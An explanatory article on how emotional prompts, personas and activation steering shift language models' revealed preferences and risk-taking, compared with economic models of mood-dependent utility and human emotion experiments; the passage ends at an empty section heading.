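# How context shifts language models' preferences, and the analogy with mood-dependent utility

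## What a utility function is and how a language model's preferences are measured

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training and then fixed, and on its input, which may contain instructions, a document, an earlier conversation and a question. When researchers ask a model to choose between two outcomes, the choice often changes with parts of the input that mention neither outcome, such as a sad story before the question or an instruction to answer as a described character. Similarly, a person may refuse a gamble when frightened but accept the same gamble when calm. Researchers now use models' choices to estimate what the models value, but an estimate made in one context may not hold in another.

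Comparing choices across contexts requires a precise way of writing preferences down, and most of this research takes it from economics.

### Preferences, utility and attitudes to risk

An agent prefers outcome x to outcome y (in symbols, x ≻ y) if it tends to choose x when it could have either. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from such choices, not from what the agent says about itself. Preferences are complete if, for every pair of outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive if x ≻ y and y ≻ z together imply x ≻ z; a violation is called a cycle. When preferences over a finite set of outcomes meet both conditions, they can be represented by a utility function U, which assigns each outcome a number so that U(x) > U(y) exactly when x ≻ y. At this stage only the order of the numbers matters, so 1, 2 and 3 work as well as 1, 10 and 500.

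We can learn more about an agent's utilities from its choices among gambles than from its ranking of outcomes alone. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose choices among gambles satisfy a few consistency axioms acts as if it maximises expected utility. For such an agent, only the zero point and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as with a temperature scale.

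A gamble that pays $100 with a probability of 50% and otherwise nothing has an average payoff of $50. Its certainty equivalent is the sure amount c that an agent values as much as the gamble. If the agent's utility for money is u(x) = x^ρ, a form called power utility, then c^ρ = 0.5 × 100^ρ, so c = 100 × 0.5^(1/ρ). At ρ = 1, the certainty equivalent is $50 and the agent is risk-neutral. At ρ = 0.5, the utility of $100 is 10, so the gamble's expected utility is 5, the same as the utility of a sure $25. The agent is risk-averse because it would trade the gamble for less than its average payoff. At ρ = 2, the certainty equivalent is about $71 and the agent is risk-seeking.

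Given a choice between the gamble and a sure $40, the agent with ρ = 1 chooses the gamble and the agent with ρ = 0.5 takes the cash. If one person behaves like the first agent when calm and like the second when frightened, no single function u(x) describes that person. Economists can instead write u(x, s), where s is the person's state. This state-conditioned utility describes how the person's preferences change between states but doesn't explain why they change.

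Fear could also lead to the same choice by changing a belief. A frightened person with ρ = 1 who suspects that the real chance of winning is only 30% values the gamble at $30 and also takes the $40, even though their utility function hasn't changed. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) address this problem for medical diagnosis in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They ask a model for the probability that a patient is ill and, separately, for its decision. They then estimate how much relative weight on avoiding a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferred decision would best explain the model's decisions, given those probabilities. All the models they tested had trouble describing the weights that their own decisions implied, which is a good reason to infer preferences from choices rather than self-descriptions.

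### Forced choices and fitted utilities

Researchers usually measure a language model's preferences with forced pairwise choices. In *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), the model is given descriptions of two outcomes, labeled A and B, and must answer the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" with one letter. The researchers repeat this many times over many pairs and record how often the model picks one outcome over the other in each pair.

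Models often favour a letter or position regardless of the option it stands for, so experimenters counterbalance by presenting each pair in both orders and averaging the answers. When Mazeika and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both when it was $1,000. The researchers conclude that the model expresses indifference by always answering "A" when the format doesn't allow a tie. Averaging turns those answers into an even split, and across a wide range of models it made the fitted utilities better at predicting choices not used in the fit.

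The fit itself follows a model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone devised in the 1920s. It assumes that the utility of each outcome o varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o). If the draws for two outcomes are independent, the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A computer searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed frequencies. If the means of two outcomes differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the formula predicts that the model picks the better outcome 76% of the time. With both standard deviations at 2, the same difference in means predicts only 64%. "Thurstonian utility" refers to this pair of numbers, a mean and a noise level for each outcome.

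Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the predictions unchanged, so choices alone cannot determine the unit of the scale. Yamin and colleagues make the same point about the related logit model, setting the noise to 1 by convention and interpreting only the ratios between costs. The convention matters when an analyst compares two contexts. If one context only makes the model more erratic, and the analyst holds the noise constant, the utilities will seem closer together although their order has not changed.

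Researchers also use fitted utilities to calculate exchange rates, or how much of one outcome is worth one unit of another. Mazeika and colleagues fit a curve U(N) = a ln(N) + b to the utility of N units of each good, then find the quantities at which two goods have equal utility. This avoids a problem with the simplest method, dividing one utility by the other, which gives a result that depends on where the scale has its zero. With these curves, GPT-4o's exchange rate was roughly ten lives in the United States for one life in Japan. If someone asks directly, the same model's answer may be that it has no such preference.

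### How coherent the fitted preferences are

*Utility Engineering* drew wide attention for claiming that language models have value systems which become more coherent as the models grow. Mazeika and colleagues used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid impact. They report 23 models in the main text, 18 of them open-weight (anyone can download the weights) and 5 proprietary, but list 33 in the appendix. Because 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they used an algorithm to select pairs of outcomes that had close fitted mean utilities and had been compared few times so far. In the NeurIPS 2025 version of the paper, the default budget for 500 outcomes works out at about 9,000 pairs, with each pair sampled ten times in each order of presentation.

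The proxy for completeness was the average confidence of the choices, which is 90% if the model picks one side of a typical pair nine times in ten. Transitivity was estimated from how often preferences formed a cycle among random triples of outcomes. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples did. The most direct test was whether the fitted utilities predicted choices on pairs not used in the fit. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, tended to do better on all three measures, and the correlation between MMLU score and the accuracy of the utilities' predictions was 0.76.

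A flexible statistical model can fit noise, so Mazeika and colleagues ran the same procedure on answers drawn at random. The utilities fitted to those answers predicted 50.3% of unseen choices, compared with 92.0% for utilities fitted to GPT-4o's answers. This shows that the choices of capable models have an order. As models increased in scale, the utility of a lottery, as inferred from their choices, also came closer to the expected utility of its outcomes.

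Later work has mostly confirmed this coherence in newer models. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then carry out the chosen one, so that the choice had a consequence. When the tasks were Quora questions or questions in that style, more capable models produced fewer cycles (r = −0.67). Without the six models with the strongest position bias, the correlation was −0.60. For professional work tasks, the same kind of exclusion left a correlation of −0.25, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Part of the rise in coherence with capability may therefore be due to position bias in weak models.

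Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered figures because they consider choices that depend on position incoherent, whatever the cause. Mazeika and colleagues treat the same behaviour as harmless indifference. The indifference reading is better for estimating what a model prefers, since averaging over orders removes the bias. It is less helpful for predicting what a deployed model will do, because a deployed model usually gets the options once, in one order.

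A model's choices can also be coherent without reflecting anything that drives the rest of its behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted Thurstonian utilities to seven recent models and predicted 94.4% of unseen choices on average. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and grant abstracts, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their text won a competition. Texts written for an outcome the model ranked high beat texts written for one it ranked low in 51.2% of blind comparisons, which is no better than chance. Texts written after the model was simply told to make an effort won 76.8% of their comparisons, so the test could detect better writing. This evidence suggests that fitted utilities describe how a model answers choice questions, and that any link to its other behaviour has to be shown separately.

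If a model's utilities are its own, they should survive changes in the prompt. Mazeika and colleagues checked this with GPT-4o and its smaller sibling GPT-4o-mini, covering five kinds of change:

- translation into other languages (seven in all, counting English)
- altered capitalisation, punctuation and spacing, and typing errors
- different phrasings of the question
- different labels for the options, such as 1 and 2 or Red and Blue
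- long software-engineering logs placed before the question

The fitted utilities correlated highly across all of these changes. The result is solid but narrow, because none of the changes gave the model a reason to choose differently. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) object that testing with text unrelated to the question shows only that inert context has no effect. In their own experiments, changing the surrounding task moved fitted utilities far more than paraphrasing did. A high correlation over 500 outcomes is also a lenient standard. The outcomes range from asteroid impacts to kayaks, so many pairs of neighbouring outcomes can swap places without lowering the overall correlation by much.

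The prompt mattered a great deal in one of *Utility Engineering*'s own experiments. To map political opinion, Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer as various American politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. This shows that one set of weights can yield very different utility functions. It does not refute the claim about the model's default values, because the model was following an instruction to imitate someone.

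### Softmax sampling as a random utility model

Thurstone's noise is an assumption about the agent's mind. In a language model the source of the noise is known, because engineers built it in. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token that could come next the network computes a score, called a logit, and the softmax rule converts these scores into probabilities. With ℓ_i for the logit of token i and τ for a setting called temperature, the rule is

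P(i) = exp(ℓ_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j / τ).

A sampler then draws one token at random according to these probabilities.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that this is formally a random utility model, the kind economists use for human choices. In this model, each token has utility ℓ_i + τε_i, where the ε_i are independent random shocks from the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail. If the token with the highest utility is always chosen, the tokens are chosen with exactly the softmax probabilities. The logits correspond to Thurstone's means, and the temperature sets the size of the noise. Unlike in Thurstone's model, all options share one noise level, and the difference between two shocks follows a logistic curve instead of a normal one.

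If only the answers A and B have non-negligible probability, the rule reduces to P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ℓ_A − ℓ_B)/τ)). At temperature τ = 1, the model has a 73% chance of choosing A if A's logit ℓ_A is 1 higher than B's logit ℓ_B.

| Logit gap in favour of A | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.8% | 95% | 82% |
| 1 | 88% | 73% | 62% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
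| −1 | 12% | 27% | 38% |

Economists who study people can't observe utilities, so they infer them from choices by assuming a form for the noise. With an open-weight model, researchers can read the logits from a single run of the network. Buchanan and Foster read them for seven open-weight models and estimated the same quantities from sampled answers for five proprietary ones. Each question offered two investment portfolios with a stated expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent. They asked each question again with the labels swapped to remove position bias. If a preference adds v to A's logit minus B's, and the letter A adds a bonus b, the gap is v + b in the first version and −v + b in the swapped version, so half the difference between the two gaps is v.

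They assumed that the value of a portfolio is μ − β(σ² + μ²), where a positive β means risk aversion. All twelve models had a positive β, from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.011 for Ministral 3 (8B). A portfolio with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% has the same value as one with a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 40% when β is about 0.0043. These estimates therefore imply that Qwen would tend to choose the riskier portfolio and Ministral the safer one.

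The formal result holds for any logits, including logits that change arbitrarily from one prompt to the next, so it does not establish that a model's logits behave like the utilities of a consistent agent. Whether they do is an empirical question, and Buchanan and Foster's own tests of it gave mixed results.

### What counts as a state, and how a shift differs from noise

With the same weights and input, a language model produces the same logits for the next token. If it answers A on one run and B on the next after exactly the same text, the sampler has drawn differently and the underlying preference is the same. Something like a mood could therefore come from only a few sources. A state here is whatever surrounds a choice in the model's input, or whatever an experimenter adds to the network's internal activations while it runs, provided that the weights and the options stay the same. An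 emotional story, a persona prompt, a half-written news article and forty earlier turns of conversation all qualify. Retraining does not qualify because it changes the weights, and temperature does not because it is a sampler setting that leaves the logits unchanged.

The order and labels of the options count as part of the measuring instrument rather than the state. This division is a convention, since the network receives both as one stretch of text, but it is useful because experimenters average results over variations in the instrument to isolate the state.

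Context shifts a model's preferences by changing its logits, and taking more samples makes the shift easier to detect. Suppose a neutral prompt gives a logit gap of 1 in favor of A, and a frightening story reduces the gap to 0. The chance of choosing A then falls from 73% to 50%. With 20 samples in each condition, the expected difference is about one and a half standard errors, so an experimenter could easily miss it or find one of similar size where none exists. With 500 samples in each, it is nearly eight standard errors. Lowering the temperature reduces the noise but distorts the size of the shift. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always chooses the answer with the higher logit, so a shift in the gap from 3 to 1 can't be detected, while a shift from 0.1 to −0.1 looks like a complete reversal.

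The distinction is less clear when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. The sampler picks each word of the reasoning, and that word becomes part of the input for the next, so the logits for the final answer vary from run to run. Averaging over repeated runs still removes this variation, but the logits from a single run no longer capture the preference.

Paraphrasing a prompt shifts the logits in a fixed direction, so taking more samples with the same wording won't cancel the effect. An experimenter who compares one neutral prompt with one frightening prompt may therefore detect a difference with high statistical confidence without knowing whether fear or phrasing caused it. For this reason, Trhlik and colleagues compare the effect of context with the variation that paraphrasing and temperature produce.

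A shift that passes this test may still not be a change in utility. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts let each model assume its own background facts, so a model that assumes cancer has already been cured may assign a low utility to news of a cure. The surrounding text can also change these assumptions. After a story about a financial crash, a model may avoid the 50% chance of $100 because its utility function for money has changed shape, or because it no longer treats the stated 50% as reliable, and the choice alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

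## How mood changes human choices, and how economists model it

The comparison between a prompt and a mood relies on experiments with incidental emotions. An emotion is incidental when its cause is unrelated to the decision, as when an investor choosing a fund is worried about a medical test. Rick and Loewenstein (2008), in *The Role of Emotion in Economic Behavior*, contrast these with integral emotions, such as fear that the fund will lose value, which come from thinking about the decision's consequences. The investor may learn something about their own tastes from an integral emotion, but an incidental one carries no information about the options, so standard economic theory gives it no role in the choice.

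### Fear, anger, sadness and anxiety

*Fear, anger, and risk* (Lerner and Keltner, 2001) argues that fear and anger affect judgments of risk differently, even though both feel bad. Earlier research had sorted moods by whether they feel good or bad, and expected all bad moods to make people more pessimistic. But a frightened person tends to see events as uncertain and beyond their control, while an angry person feels certain and in control. Lerner and Keltner predicted that these impressions would carry over to unrelated risks. In their studies, fearful people made pessimistic estimates and risk-averse choices, while angry people made optimistic estimates and risk-seeking choices. The pattern appeared both in people prone to fear or anger and in people whose emotion the experimenters had induced.

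The finding about choices has not replicated well. Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated three of the four original studies with 780 online participants. They measured risk preference with a version of a well-known problem that compares a public health programme certain to save a third of the people at risk with one that has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. The original study that used this problem had only 75 participants. The replication supported the predictions about optimism in general but not those about risk preference. Even for optimism, the raw correlation with anger was slightly negative (−0.15), although the theory predicts a positive one. Lu and colleagues did not repeat the fourth study, which induced emotions, so the causal claim has not yet had a comparable test.

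Sadness and anxiety also affect choices differently. Raghunathan and Pham (1999), in *All Negative Moods Are Not Equal*, had students read a one-page story and imagine themselves in it. In the anxious version, a doctor calls with urgent news and the story hints at cancer; in the sad version, the reader's mother dies; and in the neutral version, somebody has an ordinary day. The students then chose either between two gambles with the same average payoff, a 60% chance of $5 and a 30% chance of $10, or between a secure job with an average salary and an insecure job with a high one.

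| Share choosing the riskier option | Anxious | Neutral | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles | 24% | 38% | 45% |
| Jobs | 32% | 56% | 78% |
| Gambles, repeated, choosing for oneself | 27% | not tested | 59% |
| Gambles, repeated, choosing for someone else | 20% | not tested | 29% |

The trend across moods was strong for the choice between jobs but was not statistically significant for the choice between gambles in the original experiment. Raghunathan and Pham attribute the pattern to different goals, with anxious people trying to reduce uncertainty and sad people looking for a reward to replace what they have lost.

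These are small experiments, and a meta-analysis gives a better estimate of the typical effect, at least for fear. *The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) combined 136 effect sizes from 9,544 participants and found an average correlation of 0.22 between fear and lower risk-taking (or higher estimates of risk). Studies that induced fear in the laboratory, which come closest to a passing mood, averaged about 0.15. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a correlation of 0.15 means that a randomly chosen frightened person takes less risk than a randomly chosen calm person about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if fear had no effect.

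Individual results ranged from −0.52 to 0.84, where a negative number means that fear went with more risk-taking. Wake and colleagues could explain only part of this spread. Effects were larger in people with anxiety disorders and in tasks with real rewards, but not in studies whose participants reported the largest differences in fear. The data also don't fit well with the idea that anger makes people take more risks. If it did, frightened people should differ more from angry people than from neutral ones, but the average effect was 0.13 in comparisons with angry people and 0.25 in comparisons with neutral ones, though the difference was not significant.

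An emotion's effect also depends on the kind of risk. Kugler, Connolly and Ordóñez (2012), in *Emotion, Decision, and Risk*, used substantial real payoffs and found that fearful participants were more risk-averse than angry ones when a lottery decided the outcome, but less risk-averse when the outcome depended on what another person would do. Results for good moods are also mixed. Seo and colleagues (2010) list some experiments in which positive feelings increased risk-taking and others in which they reduced it. Matsumoto and Wilson (2022) induced five emotions in 307 students and found that the neutral group scored lowest on a questionnaire about willingness to take risks, lower even than the frightened group. So incidental emotions can change risk-taking, but nobody can yet predict the direction just from knowing which emotion a person feels.

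### Incidental happiness in a sports bar

Most of these experiments induce one mood, once, in a laboratory. Kessler, McClellan and colleagues (2020), in *Short-term fluctuations in incidental happiness and economic decision-making*, followed ordinary mood swings instead. They invited 64 people to watch American football in New York sports bars, one group for each of two games. During commercial breaks, about 15 times per person, the subjects rated their happiness from 1 to 7 and made four kinds of decision:

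- how much of $40 to give to a charity
- the highest price they would pay for a consumer good, such as headphones
- the highest price they would pay for a 50% chance of $40
- how much of $32 to send to another subject, who would receive three times the amount and could return any part of it (the recipients also stated how much they would return)

At the end, a computer picked one decision at random and paid it out for real.

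Good news from work might make someone both happier and more generous, so comparing happy and unhappy moments could mislead. Kessler and colleagues therefore used only the part of each person's happiness that they could predict from the game, a method called instrumental variables. A rise of 50 percentage points in the favoured team's chance of winning, as calculated by a sports statistics website, raised reported happiness by about half a point. Nobody reported betting on the game, so it had no obvious way to affect the decisions except through mood. The researchers then repeated the analysis with each subject's own estimate of the team's chances.

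| Change per extra point of happiness | Using the website's odds | Using the subject's own odds |
|---|---|---|
| Donation | +$1.62 (significant) | +$1.78 (significant) |
| Price for the consumer good | +$0.37 | +$0.33 |
| Price for the gamble | +$1.03 | +$0.54 |
| Amount sent to the other subject | +$1.15 | +$2.13 (significant) |

Happier people gave more to charity under both methods. The effect on trust is less certain because it depends on the subjects' own odds. As Kessler and colleagues point out, a burst of general optimism could make a fan both expect victory and trust strangers. With the website's odds, even the effect on donations is only 2.4 standard errors from zero, and a standard correction for testing five outcomes (the fifth is the share that recipients returned) would require about 2.6.

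Neither method found a significant effect for the gamble, but the experiment couldn't rule one out. The 95% confidence interval with the website's odds runs from about −$0.75 to +$2.81 per point of happiness. An argument that mood changes attitudes to risk has to rely mainly on the research on fear.

### Mood as part of the utility function

One way to model such effects is a state-conditioned utility u(x, s), where s is mood. In *The Effect of Affect on Economic and Strategic Decision Making*, Hermalin and Isen (2000) observe that the standard model ignores the decision maker's current emotional state. They add it to the model and argue that this one change accounts for a wide variety of behaviour.

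Kessler and colleagues formalize the idea to predict choices in each of their tasks. A person in mood σ who receives a payoff π has utility u(σ, π), and a better mood means a higher σ. Most of the choices depend on the marginal utility of income, the extra utility that one more dollar brings. If a better mood lowers it (in symbols, ∂²u/∂σ∂π < 0), a happy person loses less utility by giving a dollar away, so they give more. Under a further condition, which makes risk aversion fall as mood improves, they also pay more for gambles. A happy person therefore acts like someone slightly richer, since extra wealth has the same effects in ordinary economic models.

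A small example shows how this works. Suppose that a person's utility is √(m + π), where m is the amount of money that their mood is equivalent to. They divide $40 between themselves and a charity, and their concern for the recipient adds half the square root of the donation c. They then choose c to maximise

√(m + 40 − c) + 0.5√c,

and the solution is c = (m + 40)/5. In a neutral mood, with m = 0, they give $8. In a good mood worth $10, they give $10.

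The same person can also use the $40 to buy a 50% chance of another $40. The highest price x they will pay makes buying and not buying equally good:

0.5√(m + 40 − x) + 0.5√(m + 80 − x) = √(m + 40).

This gives x = 20 − 100/(m + 40), which is $17.50 in the neutral mood and $18 in the good one. The mood that adds $2 to the donation adds 50 cents to the price of the gamble. If the real ratio is similar, a $1.62 effect on donations would imply an effect of about 40 cents on the gamble, which is smaller than the 91-cent standard error of Kessler and colleagues' estimate for the gamble. Their null result on risk is therefore compatible with their model.

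The comparison with wealth can't cover every mood, however. If a bad mood makes people act as if they were poorer, sad and anxious people should both take fewer risks, but Raghunathan and Pham's sad participants took more. A model that covers both emotions needs a state s with several dimensions rather than a single scale from bad to good. But if u(x, s) can be any function of x in each state, the model fits any coherent choices within each state and can't predict choices in a new state. Kessler and colleagues' version is informative because it links the states through a single assumption that could have turned out false.

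Utility in these models also differs from how good the person feels. Adding 100 to the utility of every outcome in one mood changes none of the person's choices in that mood, so choices cannot show which mood the person is better off in. Kimball and Willis, in *Utility and Happiness*, also distinguish utility from felt happiness, which they treat as the sum of a baseline mood and a short-lived elation that depends on recent news about one's prospects.

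### Mood as a change in beliefs or probability weights

Mood could also change how likely outcomes seem without changing how much a person values them. *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* studied a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Fear raised people's estimates of risk and anger lowered them, whether the study induced the emotion or people already felt it.

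A change of belief is a poor explanation for a choice when the experimenter states the odds and the participant accepts them. Many models of choice therefore separate the probability p that a person believes from the weight w(p) they give it in the decision. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979 that people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Rick and Loewenstein describe an experiment suggesting that strong feelings exaggerate this distortion. People would pay much more to avoid losing $20 when the loss was more likely, but the probability of an electric shock hardly changed what they would pay to avoid it.

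Bracha and Brown, in *Affective Decision Making*, go further and let the weights depend on the payoffs. They model a choice as the result of a game between a "rational" process and an "emotional" process within one person. The game determines the weights, which a standard model takes as given. Bracha and Brown designed this to explain optimism bias, the tendency to treat good outcomes as more likely than they are. This bias cannot arise if weights and payoffs are independent.

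Raghunathan and Pham's last experiment bears on whether mood changes people's values or their beliefs. If anxiety made a 30% chance look worse than it is, it should also affect choices made for a stranger. The choices of sad and anxious participants differed by 32 percentage points when they chose for themselves, but by only 9 when they chose for someone else. This suggests that mood changed what the reward was worth to them. But the evidence is thin, because the difference between the two conditions was borderline significant in participants' ratings of the gambles (p = 0.06) and far from significant in their choices (p = 0.36).

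### Mood as a disruption of deliberate choice

Both accounts above assume that an emotional person still weighs outcomes by their probabilities. George Loewenstein questioned this in a 1996 article on visceral influences, such as hunger, pain and sexual desire. According to Rick and Loewenstein, a strong enough emotion can prevent deliberation and drive behaviour directly. A mildly frightened person compares the options and picks the best, perhaps with altered values or weights, whereas a terrified person runs without comparing them.

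If this is right, a utility function should describe people well in mild states and fail in intense ones. In intense states, their choices would stop responding to the sizes and probabilities of the payoffs, and might form cycles. In that case, even a separate function u(x, s) for the intense state would not fit, because the choices would not follow a single ranking.

Rick and Loewenstein's main example is a 2005 experiment by Dan Ariely and Loewenstein. Sexually aroused men were less likely than men in a normal state to say they would use a condom, though they were just as aware that withdrawal can lead to pregnancy. This is evidence against explaining the difference by a change in beliefs. It doesn't show that the men had stopped deliberating, because a utility function that puts more weight on immediate pleasure would lead to the same answers. The questions were also hypothetical. To show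 that deliberation was disrupted, an experimenter would need to observe many choices by the same person in the same state and check whether they were cyclical or insensitive to the payoffs.

A weaker form of disruption, in which emotion only makes choices more random, is easier to test. Randomness pulls the share of people who choose an option towards 50%. In Raghunathan and Pham's job experiment, 56% of neutral participants chose the riskier job, so extra randomness alone should have produced shares between 50% and 56% in the other groups. The actual shares were 32% and 78%, so moods changed which option people preferred, at least in that experiment.

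Emotion can also help people choose well. Rick and Loewenstein describe a card game in which two of the four decks offered large gains but also occasional losses heavy enough to outweigh them. Patients with damage to a part of the frontal lobe that links emotion to decisions went back to these decks sooner after a heavy loss than healthy players did, and often went bankrupt. Antonio Damasio's group concluded that the patients understood the risk but did not feel the fear that would have kept them away. Critics dispute this interpretation. Any such fear would also come from the decision itself, so the experiment does not show that an unrelated fear would be useful.

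### States of mind and states of the world

Economists also use the phrase "state-dependent utility" in an older sense that has nothing to do with mood. There, a state is a state of the world, meaning one of the ways in which something the agent does not yet know could turn out. An umbrella may be worth $20 to someone if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. If the chance of rain is 30%, taking the umbrella is worth 0.3 × $20 = $6 to them. In general, the value of an option x is

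Σ_s p(s) u(x_s, s),

where p(s) is the probability of state s and x_s is what the option yields in that state.

Because the sum covers all the possible states, the agent has a single ranking of the options, which can stay the same for life. A person is already in a mood when they choose, and the mood is the same whichever option they pick, so it is not a term in the sum. A different mood may bring a different ranking. A frightening story in a language model's prompt is like a mood because it is already part of the input when the model chooses.

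Utility and belief are as hard to tell apart in the choice to buy an umbrella as they are with moods. Someone who thinks rain is 60% likely and values an umbrella at $10 if it rains will pay up to $6 for one. So will someone who thinks rain is 30% likely and values the umbrella at $20 if it rains.

### Separating a change in utility from a change in probability weights

In the earlier example, a person values a 50% chance of $100 at $50 when calm and at $25 when frightened. Fear may have changed their utility function or the weight they give to the chance of winning.

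To compare these explanations, take a gamble that pays X with probability p and otherwise nothing. With power utility u(x) = x^ρ and a probability weight w(p), the certainty equivalent c satisfies c^ρ = w(p) × X^ρ, so

c = X × w(p)^(1/ρ).

The formula c = p²X holds if fear has lowered ρ from 1 to 0.5 and the person still uses the true probabilities, but also if fear has left ρ at 1 and the person now gives a probability p the weight p². The person's answers depend only on the combination w(p)^(1/ρ), which is the same in both cases for every probability, so no number of gambles with a single prize can distinguish the two explanations.

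The two models give different results for a gamble in which both outcomes pay something, such as an even chance of $100 or $25. With ρ = 0.5 and true probabilities, expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, and the certainty equivalent is 7.5² = $56.25. With ρ = 1 and squared weights, the better outcome has weight 0.25. The worse outcome is usually given the remaining 0.75, so the certainty equivalent is 0.25 × $100 + 0.75 × $25 = $43.75. The worse outcome's weight affects this result because that outcome now pays $25 instead of nothing.

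| Gamble | Calm (ρ = 1, true probabilities) | Fear changes utility (ρ = 0.5) | Fear changes weights (p²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of $100 | $80 | $64 | $64 |
| 50% chance of $100 | $50 | $25 | $25 |
| 10% chance of $100 | $10 | $1 | $1 |
| Even chance of $100 or $25 | $62.50 | $56.25 | $43.75 |

The answer to the last gamble doesn't show whether the person's weight or belief has changed. Someone who now believes that the better outcome has only a 25% chance will also answer $43.75. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to ask for the probability as well as the choice, as Yamin and colleagues do with language models, and assume that the person used the stated probability when choosing.

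Raghunathan and Pham's gambles can't separate the two explanations, because each had a single prize and both explanations predict that an anxious person will prefer the 60% chance of $5. Kessler and colleagues' experiment can't either, because it offered only one gamble, at one probability. A better design would still need precise measurements, because real moods probably have much milder effects than the ones in the table. If fear lowers ρ only from 1 to 0.9, the two explanations' predictions differ by about $1.56 for the even chance of $100 or $25. With 911 observations, Kessler and colleagues had a standard error of 91 cents for a gamble worth at most $40. An experimenter can collect only so many choices before a person's mood fades, but can give a language model thousands of gambles after exactly the same frightening story.

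## What emotional prompts do to risk-taking

Psychologists who study incidental emotions first put people in a mood, for example with a frightening story, then ask how they feel to check that it worked. Experiments on language models follow the same two steps, but the check is harder to interpret because a model produces a report of its feelings as it does any other text, by continuing what came before.

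### Inducing an emotion and checking the result

The most direct way to prime a model emotionally is to name the emotion it should have. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) uses prompts such as "pretend that you are highly feeling anger", usually with examples of angry text, and varies the strength by changing the adverb. Mozikov and colleagues (2024) had already used emotional prompts to study strategic games and ethical dilemmas. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (Lin, Du et al., 2026) calls such prompts convenient but unrealistic, since real emotional cues tend to be indirect and spread over long passages.

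A second method has the model write about an emotional experience. In *Inducing anxiety in large language models increases exploration and bias* (2023), Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for about 100 words on something that made it feel sad and anxious, something that made it feel happy and relaxed, or a fact it knew. They placed the request and the answer before the next task. As a check, they gave the model a human anxiety questionnaire with statements such as "I feel agonized over my problems". The average score was 2.53 after the anxious texts, 2.03 after the neutral ones and 1.77 after the happy ones.

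In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 first-person accounts of traumatic events, each about 300 words. Its anxiety score rose from 30.8 to 67.8 on a questionnaire that runs from 20 to 80, and adding a relaxation exercise brought it down to 44.4. Neutral texts had much weaker effects. But GPT-4 rated statements like "I am tense" directly after reading about an ambush or a car crash, so it may have answered as the narrator would. Ben-Zion and colleagues call "state anxiety" a metaphor, and they did not test whether GPT-4's choices changed.

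A prompt can also convey an emotion through a story without naming it. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the model first writes a short scene that would make it feel, for example, angry. The researchers then insert the scene into a new conversation as the model's own answer to the question "How are you feeling right now?" One scene describes a friend's unfair dismissal and ends with frustration building in the narrator's chest, so the emotion is clear even without the label. Three human readers matched 95% of a sample of scenes to the intended emotion. This shows that the scenes convey anger or sadness to a reader, but not that they put the model into any lasting state.

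In other experiments, the prompt expresses the user's emotion instead of the model's. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) puts an outburst such as "Oh my god, this makes me so freaking happy!" before an ordinary multiple-choice question.

Activation steering leaves the prompt alone. At each of its layers, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activations. Tak and colleagues look for a direction v that separates emotional texts from neutral ones in this space, and add it to the activations h while the model runs:

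h′ = h + k · v/‖v‖.

The number k sets the dose, and doses are not comparable between models. Tak and colleagues found that a k of 20 to 40 worked best for one model and 80 to 100 for a larger model from the same family.

Researchers also need to check that steering produces the intended emotion, and the results for fear are weak. Lin and colleagues steered Qwen2.5 models one layer at a time and asked them to pick their current emotion from seven options. Steering towards anger made "anger" the most probable answer in up to 29 of 88 layers. Steering towards fear made "fear" the most probable answer in at most 7 layers, and in none at the low doses closest to those in the main experiments. The main experiments steered a third of the layers at once, which should have a larger effect. Even so, a null result for steered fear in such a study could mean that the steering induced little fear.

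### Fear and gambles with stated odds

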